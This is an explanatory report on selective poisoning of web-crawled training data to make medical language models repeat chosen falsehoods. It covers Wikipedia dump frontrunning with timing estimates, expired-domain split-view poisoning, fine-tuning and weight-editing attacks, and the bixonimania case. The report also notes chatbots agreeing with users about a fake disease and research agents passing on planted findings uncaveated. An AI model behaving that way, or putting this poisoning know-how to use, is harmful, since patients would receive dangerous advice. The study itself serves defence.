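# Selective Data Poisoning of Web-Crawled Training Data as an Attack on Medical Language Models

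## How web pages become a medical language model

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large amount of text, much of it from the open web. Data poisoning means placing false or harmful text where developers will collect it and train a model on it. An attacker targeting medicine might publish false articles about one drug or vaccine, hoping that a later model will repeat the falsehood to a patient or doctor but otherwise behave normally.

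Many people now put medical questions to these systems. The figures in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* come from a survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026. Some 34% said they use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor at all. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful. (A patient can of course find a wrong answer helpful.)

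Suppose a pharmacist posts a short article on her website. It explains that people who take warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, should generally avoid ibuprofen because the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Two years later, a man who takes warfarin asks a chatbot what he can take for a sore knee.

### Publication and crawl

The pharmacist's article can appear without anyone's approval, and it joins a very mixed body of medical writing. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) traced the sources of medical language in Dolma, an open corpus (a body of text used to train models) from the Allen Institute for AI. They searched it for documents containing clinical shorthand, such as "HTN" for hypertension, and used the model GPT-4o to sort up to 100 documents per term by type of source. Research publications were the largest source, supplying 46% of documents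 for the typical term in one set of shorthand and 33% in another. Patient forums supplied only 1–2% for the typical term, but 56% of the documents that used "BM" for breast milk. Searching for shorthand probably overstates the share from research publications, since plain advice to patients rarely uses it. Even so, a good deal of the medical text in Dolma came from blogs, shops, news sites and forums.

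A page enters this material when a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, visits it. The most important crawls for open research come from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that keeps a free archive of more than 300 billion pages and now releases a new crawl every month. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, the latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November and was released on 23 November. It holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, and no earlier crawl had visited 767.9 million of the addresses, about a third. A new page on an obscure site therefore has a real chance of being included, but this isn't guaranteed. Some sites also turn crawlers away, for instance with a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch. The timing of a crawl matters to an attacker, for reasons explained below with the methods of planting text.

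Open research relies on Common Crawl because downloading billions of pages is slow and expensive, and Common Crawl has already done it and gives the result away. Its archives are also fixed and dated, so two teams can start from the same material and compare what they build from it. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma, and all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other leading open corpora. Wikipedia, by comparison, makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

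Most commercial developers do not publish their training corpora. Jia and colleagues listed the training data of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as unknown. Commercial models presumably also learn from a great deal of web text, but their developers mostly keep the proportions and filters private.

### From crawl to corpus

The crawler stores a page's code, including its menus, scripts and cookie notices, but developers want only the text. In the November 2026 crawl, the raw captures take up 87.78 tebibytes when compressed, and the plain-text version takes up 6.03. Many corpus builders instead run their own extraction software on the raw pages, designed to keep the main content and discard navigation and boilerplate. This would keep the pharmacist's article and often the readers' comments below it, which would then become part of the same document as the article.

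Next come the filters. The whole sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication goes by the name of curation, and the version that Graf and colleagues reconstructed from Dolma 3 is a fair example:

- Simple rules remove pages from blocked addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols, odd word lengths or heavy repetition.
- A language classifier keeps a page only if it puts the probability that the text is English above 0.65. The page must also contain at least two very common English words.
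- A quality classifier, itself a small trained model, scores the text, and the score must pass a threshold that depends on the page's topic.
- Deduplication removes repeated copies.

The pharmacist's page, a few hundred words of clear English, has a decent chance of passing these filters. A page of similar length, vocabulary and style that falsely states that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe to combine would have much the same chance, because none of the filters compares claims with medical evidence. Jia and colleagues similarly observe that web-scale filtering typically removes profanity and hate speech, while methods for finding subtle false medical claims remain little explored. Measurements of how often planted text gets through curation are discussed with the methods of planting it.

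Some corpora combine filtered web pages with edited collections. The open research group EleutherAI assembled one such corpus, The Pile, which researchers at New York University used for the main experiment on medical poisoning. *The Pile* (2021) reports that the corpus contains 825.18 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including material from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical literature. Journals publish errors and sometimes frauds, but an article has to get past editors, and usually reviewers, before PubMed lists it, so a stranger cannot quickly add text. Other parts of The Pile have no such review. The largest of these is Pile-CC, which consists of pages from Common Crawl.

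Pile-CC holds 227.12 gibibytes, more than a quarter of the Pile's raw total of 825.18, but makes up only 18.11% of the data in one full training pass. The Pile's designers repeated the sources they thought better, which raises the effective total for each pass to 1,254.20 gibibytes, while Pile-CC appears only once. A document's influence therefore depends on which part of a corpus it is in, as well as on whether it is included. Dolma 3 takes nearly all its documents from Common Crawl, so edited collections give a model trained on it much less protection.

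### From corpus to answer

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, so "the" is usually one token and "warfarin" may be two or three. Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens. C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, has about 150 billion, and version 1.7 of Dolma has 2.3 trillion. Both are too large for any team of people to check more than a small fraction of the text.

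Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of a single exercise repeated over all this text. The model sees a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the average error:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

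Here $x_t$ is the token that came next, $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the pharmacist wrote "people who take warfarin should avoid ibuprofen", training makes "ibuprofen" slightly more probable after similar wording. The formula has no term for truth or the author's qualifications, so training on the page that calls the combination safe shifts the probabilities the other way by the same mechanism.

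One page usually has little effect, and what a model learns depends heavily on how often the corpus repeats it. Jia and colleagues tested this with an existing set of hospital abbreviations. Across the models they studied, the estimated number of documents linking an abbreviation to its meaning correlated with accuracy at between 0.56 and 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match in rank. A second test, which they built themselves, included "AVSS", which means "afebrile, vital signs stable", or no fever and nothing alarming. The abbreviation occurs 10,766 times in the discharge notes of one hospital database, but only 12 documents in Dolma and none in C4 give it with its meaning. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. These are correlations, and common abbreviations may be easier for other reasons. The larger models also did reasonably well on terms with relatively few examples,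 so rarity is weaker protection against a model learning something than the correlations alone suggest.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. If the man with the sore knee typed his question into one, it might well produce three more questions in the style of a forum. In post-training, developers train the base model on example conversations, and usually on judgements of which answers are better, until it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. This takes far less text than pretraining. It can correct particular medical mistakes, but only where the training examples address them, and most of what the finished model can state about warfarin comes from pretraining.

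The man now gets his answer, which may sensibly steer him away from ibuprofen. The model generates it token by token from its parameters, without opening the pharmacist's page. Neither the man nor the developer can easily tell whether her page made any difference, because its effect is mixed with that of every other document on the subject. A false page would be just as hard to trace, and deleting it from the web would not change the trained model.

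Many chatbots can also use live retrieval, which means they look up web pages when a user asks a question and use them to answer it. A false page can mislead a chatbot this way without entering a training corpus, but only if the page is online and the search finds it. Poisoned training data instead influences the model's parameters, so it can affect answers even when the chatbot looks nothing up.

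### What counts as a medical language model

People use the phrase for systems with quite different histories, and the differences decide how much web text each one carries.

Most patients will put their medical questions to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that users in the United States could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to it. That gives the chatbot more information about the patient, but it does not replace what the underlying model learned in pretraining, so web text still has its full influence on a general chatbot of this kind.

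Hospitals and researchers often use a general model that has been trained further on medical text. Developers made Meditron, Me-LLaMA and OpenBioLLM by further training versions of Llama, Meta's family of general models, on material such as PubMed articles or hospital notes. The extra training can help a good deal. On a 100-question test of hospital shorthand built by Jia and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Me-LLaMA scored 84%, against 61% for the Llama 2 model it was built from. The 70-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM, built from the newer Llama 3, showed no such benefit, scoring 80% against the original model's 83%.

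The extra training does not erase what a model learned from web text. Jia and colleagues also questioned both kinds of model about 12 disputed medical claims, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism. When they asked directly whether there was any evidence for a claim, the medically adapted models supported it in 17% of answers and the general ones in 10%. When the question took the claim for granted ("How does X cause Y?"), the figures were 27% and 31%. The differences between the two groups mean little, because the test covered so few claims and one researcher classified the answers by hand. But the results give no sign that medical training removes misinformation learned earlier, and a hospital that chooses a model for its medical specialisation should not assume that it does.

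A few models were trained mainly on medical text from the start. BioGPT, which Microsoft researchers released in 2022, was trained only on PubMed abstracts. The training data for such a model includes almost nothing from the open web, so an attacker would have to get false claims into the biomedical literature to poison it.

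## What selective poisoning is and what attacker it assumes

Selective data poisoning is a deliberate attack that targets one subject or claim and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A model trained on web text will also learn some medical falsehoods that nobody planted, but these don't count as poisoning. NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers ran the main experiment on The Pile, uses the phrase "selective data poisoning" for attacks that target medical topics.

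### An exact definition

Let $D$ be the corpus that a developer would have built anyway, and $D'$ the same corpus with the attacker's poison documents added. Let $T$ be the set of questions the attacker cares about, such as all the ways a patient might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and let $b$ be the false answer. The attacker wants two things from a model trained on $D'$:

$$p_{D'}(b \mid q) \gg p_{D}(b \mid q)\ \text{ for } q \in T, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(q) \approx \mathrm{acc}_{D}(q)\ \text{ for } q \notin T$$

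Here $p(b \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives the false answer to question $q$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ is its accuracy. The questions are in the user's own words, with nothing added by the attacker. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studies this situation, in which false content enters during training and nothing in the later prompt activates it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) classes it as an attack with an "identity trigger", one that leaves the user's text unchanged.

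The first condition does not specify how much the probability of the false answer must rise. If it rises from 1% to 5%, the poison has had an effect, but nearly everyone who asks about warfarin will still get sound advice. A stricter standard requires the false answer to become more likely than the true one. Studies use different standards, so a reported success may mean either.

The second condition depends on which model serves as the comparison. Tian and Rizoiu gave a model from the Qwen family extra training on false statements about capital cities, then tested it on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Its accuracy fell by 4.39 percentage points, but a copy trained on matching true statements did only 0.31 points better. When they altered a fact about the spleen instead, the drop was 8.0 points and the gap between the two models was 0.2. Almost all the damage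 came from the extra training itself rather than from the false statements, so a comparison with the untouched model would have made a quite selective attack look unselective.

### The attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In selective poisoning, the attacker wants a model to repeat one false medical claim to people who ask ordinary questions. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a drug company that publishes a few documents on the web to get its product recommended for every kind of pain. Graf and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to damage the model itself, for instance by making it respond to certain phrases with nonsense. A patient would notice nonsense but would have no warning that a fluent sentence gave the wrong dose.

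Most of what the attacker needs to know is public. Common Crawl announces its crawls, and NYU Langone describes attackers who put false text online to coincide with known crawl times. The makers of open corpora publish their sources and filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run those tools too. This openness puts developers of open models at a disadvantage, though Graf and colleagues leave the size of that disadvantage to later work.

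The attacker can publish a site, comment on other people's sites, edit a wiki, or buy an expired domain, all of which anyone with a browser and a little money can do.

The attacker can't access the developer's corpus, change the training code or the model's weights, or control what a patient types. The attacker also gets no feedback until a new model comes out, which may be a year later. If that model doesn't repeat the false claim, the attacker can't easily tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter removed it, or true pages outweighed it.

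Within these limits, some attackers know more than others. In earlier work on web-scale datasets, Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows exactly which pages to target. This attacker buys expired domains that a published dataset still lists, or edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot (frontrunning). Graf and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who uses the web as an ordinary visitor does, but with software to post comments in bulk, and who neither knows nor controls which pages a crawler will visit. They compare the attack to a propaganda campaign whose readers are crawlers.

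The weaker attacker knows less, so he has to plant more texts. If a fraction $p$ of planted texts ends up in the corpus, getting $n$ copies in takes about $n/p$ attempts. If one text in a thousand survives, for example, 100 copies would require about 100,000 planted texts. The better-informed attacker needs far fewer attempts but depends on a few known sources, which their maintainers can monitor. A defence against one attacker may not work against the other.

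### Attacks that resemble it

Writers use "poisoning" for several attacks that fall outside one or more of these limits, each requiring different access and a different remedy. Fendley and colleagues reserve the term for attacks on training. They call it data poisoning when the victim trains on bad data with a sound procedure, and model poisoning when the attacker also controls the procedure and hands over a finished model. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) uses "data and model poisoning" more broadly, to include false documents in the files a company's chatbot searches.

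| Attack | What the attacker changes | When the false answer appears | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective poisoning | Public pages, before a crawl | After an ordinary question | Retraining or correcting the model |
| Backdoor | Training data | After a prompt containing the trigger | Retraining or correcting the model |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | The examples used in later training | Usually after an ordinary question | Going back to the model as it was before |
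| Weight editing | A finished model's weights | After an ordinary question | Restoring a clean copy |
| False text in the prompt | The prompt | In the same conversation | A new conversation |
| Live retrieval | Pages that a search finds | When the search finds one | Removing or blocking the page |

A backdoor changes a model's output only when the prompt contains a trigger, which in early studies was a meaningless string such as "cf". A model with a medical backdoor might give sound advice on warfarin unless the user's prompt contained that string. Ordinary patients would never type it, so the attacker must also find a way to get it into their prompts. The finding that about 250 documents can poison a model of any size is about backdoors, so an attacker using this method would still need to get the trigger into the prompt.

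The breast cancer study by Das and colleagues describes a "trigger", but its attacks are not backdoors by the definitions used here. They trained BioGPT further on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients from the Mayo Clinic, and tried to make it recommend mesna in place of Tylenol for pain. Mesna protects the bladder during some chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. In one attack they trained the model on sample answers containing the word "mesna", and in the other they edited its weights. They called this word the trigger, but the poisoned model produces it in reply to an ordinary question.

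The first attack made the planted words appear much more often in the model's answers, while the answers' fluency stayed close to normal. Das and colleagues conclude that an attacker could do the same just by putting bad data in the public domain. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they fed the poisoned examples directly to the model.

#### Poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned prompts

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used it to make models discourage vaccination, suggest dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary scans. They generated good and harmful responses to real hospital notes and fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the two sets. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after training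 on the good responses and 20.4% after training on the harmful ones. Its rate of suggesting dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%.

Poisoning barely changed scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The copy trained against vaccines scored 78.9%, compared with 81.9% for its clean counterpart, and the copy trained to order needless tests scored slightly higher than its counterpart. Newer models were no safer, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. Heavier poisoning produced larger values in the weights that fine-tuning had added, which is a possible sign of poisoning. Shrinking the largest values cut the attack's success rate for unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72% but helped less with the other tasks.

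Yang and colleagues used only poisoned examples to train the model copies they tested on exams. When they varied the share of poisoned examples, some effects kept growing until it reached about 75%. Nobody can supply three quarters of a hospital's fine-tuning data by posting on the web, but an insider or a company that sells such data might be able to.

In the same study, the harmful instructions were also put in the prompt, without any training. GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations fell from 88.1% to 6.5%. For this attack, the attacker must get text into the conversation, and the effect lasts no longer than the conversation. The attack also requires a model that follows instructions. PMC-LLaMA, a medical model that follows them poorly, suggested dangerous drug combinations in 11.4% of cases under the malicious prompt, but in 74.1% after poisoned fine-tuning.

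#### Editing the weights

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited the weights of a trained model directly. Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. In such a layer, the weight matrix $W$ turns an internal pattern $k$, standing for something like "maximum daily dose of acetaminophen" (paracetamol), into $v = Wk$, which pushes the output towards "4,000 mg". Han and colleagues calculated a small change to $W$ so that the same $k$ gives a different $v$ and the model states a false dose. If that dose were twice the real maximum, someone who took it would risk serious liver damage.

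They changed about 1.1% of the weights, all in one layer, and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. The model still gave the false versions when the question was rephrased, and a general measure of how well it predicts text did not change. In a second test, on Llama 3, edits based on 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam changed 36% of the model's answers. The edits also affected related subjects. After an edit linking aspirin to cancer treatment, the model mentioned genes, cells and chemotherapy more often. An attacker wants some spread, since patients phrase their questions in many ways, but too much would reveal the attack.

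To use this method, an attacker must download an open model, alter it, and get a hospital to adopt the altered copy. Han and colleagues distinguish it from data poisoning. In their comparison, editing did better on every measure, but they used fine-tuning a single layer on the false statement as a stand-in for data poisoning. That is very different from planting a few pages among billions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well poisoned pretraining works.

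#### Pages found by live retrieval

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested an attack that relies on live retrieval. They call it "indirect data poisoning" and state that the false data does not enter through training. They altered datasets on five subjects, none of them medical, and placed them where three AI research agents could find them. The agents retrieved the altered dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In just under half of the runs, the final report contained the planted finding with no caveat. The agent flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

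A false medical page could mislead a chatbot this way as soon as a search engine lists it, whereas poisoned training data takes months or years to reach a user. This difference in speed is the best clue to what happened in the most famous case of planted medical text.

### The case of bixonimania

On 16 March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began posting on the blogging site Medium about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented. It supposedly gave people sore eyes and pinkish eyelids after too much blue light from screens. The team then put two papers about it on the server Preprints.org, on 26 April and 6 May.

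A careful reader should have quickly recognized the May paper as fake. *Bixonimania* (2024), written under the invented name of Lazljiv Izgubljenovic and others, describes "fifty made-up individuals" and acknowledges funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. It also sorts patients into skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

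In April 2024, chatbots were describing an invented disease, bixonimania, as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

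This case fits the definition well in its goal and methods, since outsiders spread a specific false medical claim just by publishing it. It is unclear, though, whether the claim reached the models through training. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she started from the fact that language models learn from Common Crawl. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, likewise attributes the answers to training data and the way chatbots generate responses.

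Training is a very unlikely explanation for the April answers. Within about six weeks, a crawler would have had to collect the first post, and a developer would have had to filter it, train a model on it, and release that model to the public. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that pretraining data stops at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff. According to *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, the cutoff was September 2021 for ChatGPT 3.5 and April 2023 for ChatGPT 4. Pretraining data with either cutoff could not have included the word.

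Live retrieval fits much better. Bing's AI, from which Copilot developed, was already summarising search results in early 2023. In *can we trust search engines with generative ai*, Willison relays a test in which Bing's AI gave the wrong date for a train derailment in Ohio that February, which is very unlikely to have been in its training data. Osmanovic Thunström recalls noticing "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the blog posts, and she lists "taking real-time information" among the weaknesses of such systems.

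A third possible explanation requires no planted text. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so one may describe a term that is new to it as a rare condition. This could explain some of the answers to people who asked about bixonimania by name, but not the cases where chatbots produced the name themselves when users asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Later answers are harder to attribute to either training or live retrieval. Osmanovic Thunström describes conversations in which a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Smithsonian magazine dates such answers from ChatGPT to 2025, by which time a model could have trained on the posts and preprints. When *Nature* reported the story in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. A quick correction again suggests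 live retrieval or a patch by the developer, though it doesn't rule out that training contributed to the earlier answers.

Because "bixonimania" is an invented word and hardly any text containing it can be older than March 2024, it is unusually easy to test whether chatbots learned it from training or found it through live search. A researcher could switch off search and ask the symptom questions of models with training cutoffs before and after that month. If only the later models produced the name, training would be the likely source. If a model's training corpus is public, a text search would show whether it contains the planted documents. Asking about a second, unpublished invented disease would show how often chatbots treat any made-up disease as real. The most convincing test would be to train two copies of a small model, one with the planted documents and one without. Neither Osmanovic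 Thunström's interview nor Smithsonian magazine's account reports a test of this kind, so bixonimania is so far good evidence about live retrieval but weak evidence about poisoned training.

The fictitious disease also appeared in a medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a teaching hospital in northern India. One sentence calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the May preprint. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree. The preprint stayed online for almost two years. The notice that replaced it, *Withdrawn*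 (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), is dated 10 April 2026 and gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason.

This claim reached a journal without the team submitting anything there, though journals are supposed to be the hard part of the medical literature for an outsider to get into. A model trained on journal articles gathered between November 2024 and March 2026 could have learned the claim from an apparently respectable source. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real, which is plausible, but she offers no measurement of this effect.

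### The argument in six premises

The bixonimania case is not enough to show that selective poisoning endangers medical language models. That claim rests on six premises, and the attack works only if premises 1 to 4 are true of the same text and the same model. For example, a laboratory finding that a certain amount of poisoned text changes a model is weak evidence if curation would have removed those documents. However, an attacker can partly offset a weakness in one premise through another, since an attacker who loses 99 of every 100 texts can plant a hundred times as many.

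1. Crawlers collect text that an outsider has planted on the web.
2. Enough of this text survives curation to enter a training corpus.
3. A dose that an outsider could realistically supply is enough to make a model favour the false claim, despite the true pages on the same subject.
4. The effect outlasts post-training and any further medical training, and it shows in answers to ordinary questions.
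5. The tests that developers and hospitals normally run don't reveal it.
6. Medicine offers somebody a motive for the attack and an opportunity to carry it out.

If all six are true, someone with a motive but no inside access can make a widely used model give false medical advice on a chosen subject, probably without the developer noticing.

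## How planted text gets into a training corpus

The first two of the six premises are that crawlers collect the attacker's text and that enough of it gets through curation. The evidence comes mainly from two studies. One concerns Wikipedia, where a false edit rarely lasts long but an attacker could predict when the site's next snapshot would be taken. The other concerns comments on ordinary web pages, where the attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and curation discards most of the planted text.

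### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Anyone can edit the Wikipedia article on warfarin to say that ibuprofen is a safe painkiller to take with it, though someone will probably revert the edit soon. Frontrunning works because developers don't train on the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape its pages and instead offers complete copies, called dumps, for download. If Wikipedia copies the article into a dump while it contains the false sentence, the sentence stays in that dump permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later.

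Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out when this succeeds. Let $t$ be the moment at which the dump copies an article, and $\Delta$ the time moderators need to notice a bad edit and undo it. An edit made at time $e$ ends up in the dump if

$$t-\Delta < e \le t$$

Suppose the dump reaches the warfarin article at 14:00 and a moderator would take 40 minutes to undo the edit. The dump captures an edit made at 13:30. It misses one made at 13:10, which is undone by 13:50, and one made at 14:05, which comes too late. Someone who edits at a random moment in the month will almost always miss this 40-minute window, so the attacker needs a good estimate of $t$.

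For English Wikipedia he could get one. At the time of the study, dumps began on the 1st and the 20th of each month, and Wikimedia published live statistics on their progress. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole job took nearly a day, so the starting date alone wasn't enough, but the pace hardly varied from one dump to the next. The time at which the new dump would reach article $i$ was therefore roughly

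$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the new dump, and the term in brackets is how long the previous dump took to reach the same article. If the previous dump got to warfarin after 14 hours, the next one should too.

Wikimedia didn't publish when it copied each article into a dump, but anyone could estimate this from the public edit times and the dump's contents. The copying time had to fall between the last edit included and the first one left out. Those edits might be days apart for a rarely edited article, but each program copied its articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the gap. Carlini and colleagues estimated past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and their forecasts for the next dump were mostly right to within about 30 minutes.

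They then measured how quickly moderators undo edits by searching the notes on every English Wikipedia edit from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases that editors use when they reverse a change. About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour. Given the two timing errors combined, an attacker could expect to place an edit within about an hour of the copying time. By this rough estimate, about a third of bad edits would last long enough to be copied.

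Their final estimate is much lower, at 6.5% of articles. They knew each copying time only as an interval, from $t_i^{\text{low}}$ to $t_i^{\text{high}}$, and they assumed the worst at both ends:

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat t_i+a\le t_i^{\text{low}}]$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, $\hat t_i$ is the forecast, and $a$ shifts all the edits earlier or later. The last factor is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest moment the dump could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. The factor before it is the chance that no one reverts the edit by the latest such moment. An earlier edit is less likely to miss the dump, but a moderator is more likely to revert it before the dump copies the article. The value of $a$ that best balances these two risks gives $A = 0.065$.

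Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure, and no one has observed such an attack. They made no edits themselves because they thought it would be unethical. They also concede that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried to vandalise thousands of articles, so an attacker could not realistically alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia. On the other hand, they allowed only one attempt per article, and their data on reversions include only the edits that somebody noticed. An altered dose in a little-read article might stay up for months, in which case the attacker wouldn't need to time the edit.

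For selective poisoning, the shortage of suitable articles is probably a bigger obstacle than the timing. Perhaps a dozen English articles have a natural place for a sentence about warfarin and ibuprofen. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of getting into a given dump, an attacker who edited all twelve would get fewer than one in on average. Frontrunning can put a false claim in a source that developers trust, but it can't supply hundreds of documents on one subject. Frontrunning also mattered more when corpora were smaller. English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of The Pile and far less of Dolma 3.

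Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and estimated that between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles could be poisoned, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so its copying timetable is easier to predict. Some of the low estimates, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, may be low only because few edits leave wide intervals, which lower the estimate under the worst-case method. Multilingual corpora have also relied more on Wikipedia than English ones have. The multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

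### What Wikimedia has changed since

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the weakness before they published, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. The dumps in the study are now more than four years old, and the dump timetable has since changed.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, records a decision on 12 January 2026 to stop the mid-month dumps and publish a new kind of export alongside the old one. The dump due on 20 January never started, which surprised several people whose software depended on it. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* describes the snapshots as monthly and marks the old text dumps as deprecated. But an engineer explains in the tracker that there is no plan to remove the old job that produces the file of current articles, so developers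 can still train on a dump from the old system.

Limiting dumps to one a month gives an attacker fewer chances per year, but it does little to protect any particular model, because a developer who trains on a single dump is exposed only to that one.

The new exports could make more of a difference, making frontrunning either easier or harder. They draw on a central table with the current text of every page, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes as updated daily. If an export takes all its pages from one state of the table, every article has the same cut-off. Frontrunning might then be easier, because an attacker would have to learn one time instead of estimating thousands, but it would be harder if the cut-off is hard to see from outside. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives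 reliability as the reason for the change and does not mention frontrunning. The 6.5% estimate depends on articles being copied in a slow, steady order, so it can't simply be applied to the new exports.

Some developers may use Wikimedia's commercial service instead of the public dumps. It supplies regularly updated copies and single articles on demand. If a developer fetches articles whenever it chooses, an attacker has no schedule for timing edits.

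### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

Carlini and colleagues also describe split-view poisoning, which works on datasets that list web addresses and leave each user to download the content. Many large collections of captioned images work this way, partly because of copyright and storage. Some of the domains expire before the content is downloaded, and whoever buys one can serve any content from its listed addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two well-known collections.

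"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested whether anyone still downloaded datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, some of them on expired domains. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten such datasets, logged the requests, and returned only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned by serving altered content instead. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack and found none.

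Buying a web domain after its pages have been crawled is a minor route into a medical language model. Common Crawl distributes each page as it was when the crawler fetched it, so a later change of owner does not affect the stored copy. Models that also interpret images are more exposed if their developers download training images from a list of web addresses. Even then, the attacker controls only the image, because the dataset already contains the caption.

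### How far timing matters on the rest of the web

NYU Langone describes an attacker who times false text to coincide with a crawl, but Common Crawl's schedule is much too loose for the precise timing that worked on Wikipedia.

The crawls don't start on a fixed day. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) dates that crawl to 2 to 18 June, and the next one ran from 7 to 25 July. The order within a crawl is also hard to predict. A Common Crawl engineer explains in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* that the crawler works through 100 batches of addresses in sequence. It keeps up to 100 or 200 addresses from the same site together, to avoid repeating each site's preliminary checks, and assigns small sites to batches more or less at random. The June 2026 crawl still had 100 batches. If they took equal time, each would have lasted about four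 hours, but an outsider doesn't know which batch contains his page, so he can predict only that it will be crawled some time in the next two or three weeks.

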